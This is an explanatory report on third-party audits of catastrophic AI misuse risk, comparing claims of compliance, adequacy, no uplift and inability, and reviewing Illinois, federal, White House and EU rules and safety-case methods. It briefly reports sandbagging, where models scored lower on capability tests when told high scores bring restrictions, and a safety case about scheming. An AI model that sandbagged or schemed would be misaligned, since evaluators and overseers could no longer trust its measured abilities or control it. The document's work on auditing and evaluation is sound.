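# Third-party audits of whether AI models can help cause large-scale disasters

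## What an audit of catastrophic misuse would be asked to show

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines an AI developer's claims, practices or systems against a stated standard. Laws, bills and company pledges of 2026 call for such audits to cover catastrophic risk, including the risk that somebody uses an AI model to help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. In September 2026, the journalist Jacek Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of this kind.

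People who call for audits also disagree, often without noticing, about what the auditor should establish. "The model is safe" could mean that the company followed its own rules or that the model cannot help an attacker. These claims need different evidence.

### Frontier models and misuse

General-purpose AI models learn patterns from very large collections of text and other data, and can then do many different things, such as answering questions, writing software and operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of standard tests,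 so an unchanged model can lose that status as others improve.

Developers train an AI model on broad data rather than programming its abilities one by one. They then test it to find out what it can do, and new abilities sometimes appear that they did not predict. Because no design document lists a model's abilities, someone has to investigate whether it could help with a weapon.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it separately from malfunctions, in which a system fails or acts in ways nobody intended, including scenarios in which people lose control of it. An auditor of misuse has to find out what a determined person could get out of the model, while an auditor worried about a model acting on its own has to find out what it tends to do. But a model's tendencies can also mislead an auditor of misuse. In some experiments,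 models scored lower on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would bring restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Audits, evaluations and self-reports

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterizes an AI system or the organization that runs it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. That result concerns the model's knowledge and does not show whether a person with no laboratory training could act on the advice, whether the company's filters would have blocked it, or whether the company followed its own procedures when it released the model.

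A self-report is a developer's own account of its model's risks. These reports are useful because insiders know the most about a model, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on them alone. First, developers can only partly foresee the outside risks of what they build, and close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts. Second, developers have a conflict of interest, since the company that wants to release a model on time also decides whether it is safe to release.

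A dispute from early 2026 shows what an outside reader can add. In a Risk Report that February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. The evaluation organization METR examined the argument with access to some non-public material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Even a true conclusion can be badly supported, and a reader who has only the developer's own report will struggle to tell. This review covered automated research rather than misuse, but a claim about weapons could have the same problem.

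An audit is broader than an evaluation and more independent than a self-report. The auditor may run tests, read internal records, interview staff and check whether the company's statements are accurate, and then has to reach a conclusion against a standard. Policy debates do not always follow this usage. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" for proposals that include audits of particular uses, certification by private bodies, government approval before release, and outsiders embedded inside companies. To show why scope matters, the center points to a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

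### Four claims that sound alike

An auditor of catastrophic misuse might have to support any of these claims:

1. Compliance: the developer followed its rules.
2. Adequacy: the developer's safeguards reduce the risk enough.
3. No material uplift: even without safeguards, the model would not add much to what an attacker could already do.
4. Total inability: the model cannot help at all.

Suppose a village holds a baking contest for beginners, and an AI company promises that its model will not help anyone make the winning wedding cake. The company's rules require a filter to block questions about wedding cakes during contest week and staff to test the filter every morning.

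Checking compliance is the easiest job because it can be finished. The organizers hire someone to confirm that the filter was on and that seven mornings of test records exist, though those records might be incomplete or false.

Showing that a filter is adequate is harder than showing that it works as the rule requires. A filter can follow the rule exactly and still miss a user who splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions over several days. The auditor has to think like someone trying to get around the filter, including with tricks nobody has tried yet. The auditor also has to decide how much leakage is tolerable, and records can't settle that.

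To test a claim of no material uplift, auditors would turn off the model's filter, recruit beginners, and compare those who use the model with those who use other sources. If the task were baking a cake, the other sources would be cookbooks and videos. If both groups baked equally well, the model might be useless for cakes, but the beginners might also have asked it poor questions, or there might have been too few of them for a difference to show.

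An audit cannot show that a model is completely unable to help. The model can convert ounces to grams and translate a French recipe, and one useful answer to one person is enough to refute the claim. To confirm it, an auditor would have to go through every question that anyone could ask.

The last three claims are also ordered by logical strength. A model that cannot help at all gives no material uplift, and if a model gives no material uplift, its safeguards are adequate because they have nothing to prevent. The reverse does not hold, so an audit must show more at each step from adequate safeguards to total inability. Compliance is not part of this order, because a company can fully follow poor rules, or can break good ones without causing harm.

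*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) separates reviews of whether a company follows its framework (its documented rules for catastrophic risk) from reviews of whether the framework is good enough. In the first kind, a reviewer might translate the framework into a list of specific controls, then check whether the company has put each one in place. This reviewer can only check what the framework contains. For example, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has measurable thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks, but leaves nuclear and radiological threats in a category for further research. It also gives priority to biological tests and uses them as the indicator for chemical capability too. A company could comply fully with those rules without ever running a separate chemical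 test, and it would take the second kind of review to judge whether that is wise.

A safeguard keeps users from getting dangerous help from a model that could give it. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, are filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that these filters had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, starting in May 2025. An auditor who judged the filters by their design alone would have missed this. Anthropic reported the gap itself, which is some evidence in favor of self-reports. Even when filters run on every chat, people trying to get around them adapt. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it expects to keep meeting its standard for protections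 against chemical and biological misuse but cannot guarantee this.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the tools they already have. In the wedding cake contest, it is the difference in results between the two groups of beginners. The evidence on weapons is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one study in which models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, and earlier studies that found small effects or none. Researchers use stand-in tasks because the real experiment could break national laws or weapons treaties, so they can only infer from the results how much a model would help with a real weapon.

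Developers once relied on the claim that their models gave no material uplift. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Neither company said it had definitive evidence that they would. In August 2026, OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. "Cannot rule out" means that the evidence is inconclusive, but people misread it as an admission that the model is dangerous or as a hint that it probably is not. When a developer says this, the auditor's focus shifts from what the model can do to whether the safeguards hold.

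The public may not follow these distinctions. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what people believe an audit guarantees and what the auditor had a mandate to examine. If a company announces that it has passed an audit for catastrophic risk, many people will likely think its model cannot help a terrorist, when the auditor may have established only that the company did what its own framework required.

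### What a workable claim has to name

An audit can't realistically require a model to give no help at all with weapons. A model that can teach school chemistry, explain how infections spread or find a bug in a program gives some help to anyone who needs that knowledge to build a weapon, as a textbook does. Much of the information relevant to weapons is already on the internet. To remove all help from a model, a developer would have to remove the general knowledge that makes it useful in medicine and in defending computers, and nobody is proposing that.

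Evidence can support or undermine a claim only if the claim specifies who is getting the help, what else that person could use, how large a harm is at stake, and over what period the claim should hold. The thresholds at which OpenAI and Anthropic call for stronger protections specify some of these details. Saying that a model falls below one of these thresholds is a limited version of the claim that it provides no material uplift.

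| | OpenAI: "High" biological and chemical capability | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Anthropic: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None named | For example, the best AI models as of 2023 |
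| Harm | Known biological or chemical threats | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more |
| Period | None named | None named | None named |

An audit can reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which actor it considers. Advice that greatly improves a novice's chances may tell a specialist nothing new, while a tool that speeds up expert work may be useless to someone who cannot run the equipment. Experts still disagree about which group gains more from AI.

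The choice of baseline matters at least as much. If an auditor compares each new model with the best one already on sale, ten releases in a row could each add only a little and pass, yet add a great deal together. Fixing the baseline at 2021 or 2023 prevents this, but the comparison becomes more artificial each year, and a new model can fail even if an attacker could get the same help from a competitor's model.

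An audit needs to specify the size of harm with a number or a clear comparison. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That damage figure is far above the $1 billion threshold in the US laws on catastrophic risk. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and handles the statutory definitions in separate documents. An auditor cannot assume that a finding under one definition holds under another.

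None of the three thresholds has an end date, so an auditor would have to supply one. Developers change their models and the software around them, and users find new ways to use the models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The four parts combine into a claim such as "For six months after release, a person with a science degree and no laboratory experience will not be materially more likely to cause thousands of deaths with this model than with the tools of 2023." An auditor could at least begin to test that. But "materially" still needs a definition, and companies use similar words in their thresholds, such as "meaningful" and "significantly", without attaching figures to them. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make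 a "strong argument" for safety, similar to what engineers call a safety case, and concedes that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is.

### From the claim to the evidence

To choose tests, an auditor needs a threat model, which is a description of who might cause the harm, with what skills and resources, and by what steps. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons outlines a team that has money and trained scientists but lacks one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would have to recruit without the model's help. An auditor working from this threat model would test whether the model can stand in for the specialist, not whether it knows undergraduate biology. If the threat model is wrong, for instance because the real obstacle is obtaining materials, even good test results will be of little use in judging the risk.

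The auditor also has to draw out the model's full performance, through better prompts, added tools or further training. This is called elicitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, for some models, outside groups reportedly built extra software around the model and obtained stronger cyber performance than tests before release had measured. The earlier tests had missed some of what the models could do, and the testers could not have known this from their results.

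Similarly, an auditor may find no dangerous capability because the model lacks it or because the auditor failed to detect it. Which of the four claims can evidence support?

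## What laws, bills and pledges require auditors to find

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires outside auditors to report on compliance at large AI developers. A bill in Congress would also require a judgment of adequacy for the very largest developers. An accord between the White House and six companies provides for external auditors but does not specify what they must conclude. None of the three requires anyone to certify that a model gives attackers no material uplift.

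### Legal definitions of catastrophic risk

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. Both definitions cover a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. Both texts apply only to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The Illinois wording comes from the engrossed bill, the version that the state senate sent to the other chamber, so the signed Act may differ.

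The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act differ on what kind of help counts as misuse. The Illinois Act covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The FRONTIER Act covers assistance "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. Under the Illinois Act, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight.

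Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital network, and checks the model's work at every step. This would be help with a cyber weapon under the federal bill. Under the Illinois Act, the developer could argue that the definition doesn't cover this case because a person was in charge throughout. An auditor working under that Act might have no legal reason to look at how well the model assists human hackers, unless the company's own framework covers it.

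A testable claim about misuse specifies an actor, a size of harm, a baseline and a period. These definitions specify the size of harm and part of the baseline, but they don't specify the actor or the period. "Expert-level" describes the help rather than the person who gets it, so an auditor could reasonably test for novices, specialists or both.

Both texts exclude information that the public can already get, in much the same form, without using a foundation model (the statutory term for a general-purpose model). The auditor therefore compares the model with a baseline of libraries and websites, and a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answers.

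This exclusion is easy to apply to single facts but hard to apply to help with a person's specific problem, such as working out why an attempt failed. A developer could argue that a long conversation with its model contained only public facts. An auditor could answer that nobody had published that selection of facts for that person's problem. Neither text settles whether "information" means each fact or the whole conversation.

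The FRONTIER Act refers to public availability twice. Its exclusion rules out foundation models as a public source, but its weapons clause has no such restriction. If an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, already gives some kind of help, a developer could argue that this help is publicly available and that the weapons clause therefore does not apply. On that reading, each dangerous open-weight model would lower the standard for later models.

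### Substantial compliance in Illinois

Starting on January 1, 2028, a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must hire a third-party auditor with relevant expertise each year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

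The auditor checks whether the company complies with a whole section of the Act, which requires more than following its own framework. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.

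The ban on misleading statements could lead an auditor to consider questions about the model itself. Suppose a company announces that its model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. To confirm that the company obeyed the ban, the auditor would have to weigh the evidence for that claim. The Act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor would not have to prove the claim true, but would have to judge whether the evidence made it reasonable.

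The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, measures to reduce risk, and the use of third parties to assess both. The company chooses the thresholds and measures. It may not even have to use third parties, since it could say that its approach is to use them rarely.

The engrossed Illinois bill does not define "substantially complied" or "material deviations", so auditors could disagree about how serious a lapse is. For example, one auditor might call the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters material because it lasted so long, while another might call it minor because it affected only contractors' chats.

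The Illinois text gives auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require auditors to read documents on its premises. The text does not mention interviews or access to the model, whereas the federal bill lists records, personnel and systems. An auditor in Illinois who wanted to run new tests might therefore depend on the company's cooperation.

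Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can cut passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy, and the company may still redact the report if they ask for access to it. This is a serious limit for misuse audits, because the details that show whether a biological test was any good are also those a company has most reason to withhold for public safety. Officials could therefore see the auditor's conclusion but little of the evidence for it.

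Only the attorney general can sue. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue. These fines apply to companies that skip the audit, mislead the public or fail to follow their own frameworks. An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, though it could give the attorney general evidence of one.

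### Two examinations under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026, and it is still a bill. According to the journalist Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Congress was at an impasse over AI at the end of September, and President Trump still opposed federal legislation.

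The bill would create two tiers of developers. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual compliance audit. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal license. Because the lower tier depends mostly on spending, it could include a heavily funded laboratory whose revenue is too low for the Illinois Act to cover it.

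The federal compliance audit resembles the Illinois one and uses the same phrase, "substantially complied". But the auditor would check compliance only with the company's framework. The bill separately forbids companies to knowingly mislead readers in their reports on new models, but the compliance auditor would not have to check this. Companies would also have less freedom in writing their frameworks, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days.

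An IVO would have a harder job because it would judge whether the company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and "mitigation of detected risks" are adequate, as well as report whether the company followed its framework. It would also assess models that the company uses only internally.

Because the bill refers to "detected" risks, a company that searches hard for dangerous capabilities will have more risks to mitigate than one that searches carelessly. To catch the careless company, the IVO has to find fault with its monitoring, so it must judge how hard the company should have looked. The bill leaves that standard to later regulations and to the methods each IVO proposes in its license application.

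The IVO would report at least every six months and send its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. It would have to disclose any limits on what it could examine. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems. The IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. If new information undermined an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

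The public would see a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could obtain the full report and its supporting materials on request, including the evidence about weapons that the public version leaves out. State attorneys general who opt in could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions they consider too broad.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the bill's sponsors, lists a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules on reporting or IVO assessments. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, over a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a single violation.

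But the fines in the section on IVOs are for failing to hire one, denying it access or not submitting the required reports. A company would not owe a fine simply for failing the assessment. Regulations would determine when it had to take corrective action. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

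### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The IVO's verdict would depend on the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. For a single kind of disaster, one natural reading is:

B > p × L

B is the expected benefit over some period, p is the probability of the disaster in that period with the safeguards in place, and L is the loss if it happens.

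Suppose a model's expected benefits are $50 billion a year, and the disaster is an attack that would do $1 trillion in damage. The model passes as long as the yearly chance of the attack is below 5%. Few people would call a 1-in-20 chance of such an attack acceptable. The test is even more permissive for smaller disasters, because the same model would pass even if an incident that did $2 billion in damage were certain to happen.

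Including deaths in the comparison requires a dollar value per life, which the definition does not set. At $10 million per life, roughly what US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, a million deaths would count as a $10 trillion loss. The same model could then pass with nearly a 1-in-200 chance each year of causing that many deaths.

The word "ensure" may make the test stricter. Suppose an IVO can say only that the yearly probability of the trillion-dollar attack is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. The break-even point of 1 in 20 lies inside that range, so the IVO cannot say that the benefits outweigh the risk. On a strict reading, the model fails because nobody could narrow the estimate, even though nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. On a looser reading, the IVO could use its best guess and pass the model if that guess is below 1 in 20. Regulators or courts would have to decide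 between these readings.

The definition has other consequences under either reading. Two models could be equally helpful to someone building a weapon and get opposite verdicts because one is a more popular programming assistant. The IVO would need a forecast of each model's benefits, and the company, which has the best data for that forecast, would have a strong incentive to be optimistic. Once the benefits outweighed the risk, the definition would not require the company to add even a cheap safeguard that halved the remaining risk.

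There is still a good case for weighing benefits. Regulators commonly do it, and a standard that ignored benefits could keep useful models from doctors and network defenders because of small or speculative dangers. The definition also specifies what "enough" means, which many company frameworks do not. But the method works best for harms such as car crashes, where analysts can count many past cases. AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks have no such record, so p is largely a guess, and a modest change in it can reverse the verdict.

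An inability finding (a conclusion that the model could not give material help even without its safeguards) would make the comparison much easier. If the model adds almost nothing to the probability of an attack, even modest benefits outweigh the risk from misuse. The bill would not require companies to show that their models give no material help, but it would give them a strong reason to try.

### The White House accord

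President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on September 29, 2026. Its four steps are voluntary. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies would adopt "robust internal controls" and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls were working. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports.

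"Working" could mean that the controls run as designed (compliance) or that they reduce the risk enough (adequacy). The controls Duball describes are meant to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) and to prevent models from hacking. An auditor could examine human misuse as part of "capabilities", but two companies might give their auditors very different instructions.

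The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027.

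The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before finishing the standards the auditors will apply. An auditor could use the time to press for better standards, but would then be judging the company against rules the auditor had helped write. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

The reported terms also set no level of acceptable risk, give auditors no right to particular records, and do not require companies to publish the results. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start. For now, a company could fulfill the pledge to hire an auditor even if the auditor reached no conclusion about catastrophic misuse.

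### Other laws and bills

That same week, a Republican objection in the Senate blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Warner planned to keep pressing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Warner's Secure AI Development Act, from July 2026, would rely on government testing instead of private audits. It may not be the bill that the objection blocked. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the bill would give the federal government mandatory access to the most capable models. Under the existing Executive Order 14409, companies can choose whether to offer their models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Under Warner's bill, the director of the National Security Agency would share guidance about security threats, and companies could decide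 whether to act on it. Companies would not need approval before release, and nobody would have to certify any claim about a model's safety.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit. Under SB 53, companies must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they are free to involve none.

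Newsom had vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 that would have required an annual independent audit of compliance, much as the Illinois Act does. But one of its duties was to take reasonable care to prevent models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. An auditor cannot determine whether a company met that duty without judging whether its safeguards were good enough. A compliance audit can therefore become an adequacy assessment if the law imposes a broad enough duty.

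The European Union puts more weight on outside tests of the model itself. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include help with weapons and cyberattacks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Companies that signed its safety chapter agreed to have independent external evaluators test their models. They can skip this step if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and reports to the European Commission's AI Office.

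The evaluators produce evidence about the model but do not certify that its risk is acceptable. On August 2, 2026, under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is for breaking the Act, so a company that declined to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

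### How the texts compare

| | Claim certified | Standard | Frequency | Who sees the report | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Compliance | The Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the company's own framework | Annual from 2028 | Public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Compliance | The company's framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Annual | Public, with redactions; the Under Secretary also gets an unredacted copy | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
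| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill) | Adequacy, with a finding on compliance | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every six months | Company and Under Secretary in full; public with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders for imminent risk |
| White House accord | Controls are working | Internal standards due in January 2027 | None set | A committee of the company's board | None |
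| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | None | No audit duty | None | No audit report | None for lack of an audit |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Compliance, including reasonable care | The bill's safety duties | Annual | Public, with redactions; state attorney general | None, because it never became law |
| EU Code of Practice | None; outsiders test the model | The company's criteria for acceptable risk | Before release, with exceptions | AI Office | Fines for breaking the AI Act |

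### Auditing companies against their own rules

Compliance audits under the Illinois Act and the federal bill would largely check whether companies follow the rules in frameworks they wrote themselves. This has some advantages. Developers know their models better than legislators do, and a law that prescribed today's best tests could soon require outdated ones. Companies can try different methods, and regulators can later adopt those that work. The frameworks are also enforceable. In Illinois, a company that skips its own tests risks a fine, and one that materially changes its framework has to publish a justification.

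Compliance audits can also catch failures that good rules do not prevent. An outside auditor who checked Anthropic's records might have found the gap in its filters sooner. Because the auditor compares conduct with a written rule, another auditor can check the conclusion.

The most serious problem is that companies have an incentive to write weak rules for themselves. Suppose one company promises to test its filters every morning and misses three days in a year. Another promises to test them "as appropriate" and does so twice that year. An auditor would report three missed tests at the more careful company and possibly none at the other. If companies can be fined for breaking specific promises but not for making vague ones, their lawyers will advise them to be vague.

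Companies can also change the frameworks they are audited against. The Illinois Act gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and justify the change. A company could raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross, release the model, and publish its reasons afterwards. An auditor would then measure the release against the new threshold. The publicity might deter companies from doing this, but only if outsiders understood the change well enough to object.

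An auditor who notices that a framework is weak may have no duty to report the weakness. Under the Illinois Act and the federal compliance audit, the auditor recommends ways to improve compliance with the existing requirements. Neither requires the auditor to recommend better thresholds or to point out that the framework omits a plausible route to a weapon.

Minimum federal requirements would help with the vaguest promises. Critics of self-regulation want to go further. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center, who says reducing AI's risks requires robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. If a company's model caused harm, vague wording in its framework would not necessarily protect it from liability. But liability works mainly through the threat of having to pay afterwards, and no company could fully compensate the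 victims of a large enough attack.

A company's self-written rules are a reasonable basis for checking whether it keeps its word, but telling the public that its models are safe requires an outside judgment of adequacy, such as the IVO assessment. An IVO would still have to estimate how likely a model is to help cause a disaster, and the bill's comparison of benefits and risks does not supply that estimate. To argue that the probability is low without relying on safeguards, a developer has to start from what its model fails to do.

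## How an argument that a model is incapable is put together

Suppose a developer runs forty tests of whether its model can help with weapons, and the model fails them all. An auditor can't tell from the results alone why failing these particular tests should be reassuring. The developer has to supply that reasoning, and engineers in older industries have a format for presenting it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this reactor is safe to run at full power". Engineers break the claim into narrower ones about the cooling, the containment and the staff, and keep dividing them until each is specific enough for a test result or inspection record to support it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear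 industry in 1965. Aviation now uses them too.

Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough, and the use of safety cases then spread, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). The reader of a safety case assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The argument also has to justify the thresholds in the developer's framework, which compliance auditors take as given.

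### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond could be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because a credible security chief vouches for the arrangements (deference). An argument that relies on safeguards is a control argument. An inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the model and removes every restriction.

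The argument has five steps:

1. A red team, which plays the part of the attackers, lists the ways people could use the unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe.
2. The team chooses proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that a model should be able to do if it could do the dangerous ones.
3. The developer trains the model to do the proxy tasks, for example on solutions written by people.
4. The model still fails.
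5. The developer argues that the failure carries over to the real tasks, to attackers who may be cleverer than the red team, and to the whole period of release.

Training the model on worked solutions tests whether it failed earlier only because nobody asked it in the right way. If it still can't do the task, it probably lacks the ability.

In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the threat is a terrorist who asks a chatbot for instructions, and the proxy task is to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions about weapons development. The 50% threshold is arbitrary, and a model that scores 45% might still answer the one question an attacker needs. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by also testing easier versions of each task. If the model fails those too, a modest improvement after release is unlikely to make it dangerous. GPT-2, an early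 OpenAI model, had such a margin.

### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. Their template has five levels, and every level below the first depends on an assumption:

1. **Objective.** Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Threat models.** The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure. The developer makes a similar claim for each other combination of attacker, method and target. *Assumption: the list includes every serious threat.*
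3. **Proxy tasks.** The model does poorly on practice puzzles in finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assumption: a model that fails the puzzles could not help much in a real attack.*
4. **Test settings.** Testers try the model as an automated agent, as an agent with human hints, and as an assistant to people. *Assumption: attackers would not use it in some better way.*
5. **Results.** Scores stay below apprentice level in every setting. *Assumption: the testers got the model's best performance.*

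To set the pass mark, testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices score using only internet search. The developer can then say whether the model raises people's scores from one level to the next.

Goemans and colleagues state the objective in words because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk. They also leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable given the benefits. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization would have to make that judgment itself, so a completed template would give it only part of what it needs.

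### Missing threats

Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional attacks, which experts can list from experience, and novel attacks, which resemble nothing seen before. The two categories cover every possible attack by definition, but the unknown threats all fall into the novel category, and testers can't write proxy tasks for attacks they haven't imagined.

For novel attacks, the developer would instead watch for new threats after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. These are safeguards, so the case no longer rests on inability alone. They also work poorly for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to its claim about novel attacks, without an argument connecting them. A shutdown plan shows that the company is prepared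 to respond, but an auditor would still need a reason to think it would respond in time to prevent the damage.

The list of conventional attacks can have gaps too, partly because governments keep some methods secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the threats that require the least ability, because a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. But models don't always learn easy things before hard ones. A model could be bad at coaching a beginner through a simple attack and still save an expert weeks on a sophisticated one.

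Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a gap of this kind. The case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, but it is structured like a misuse case. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

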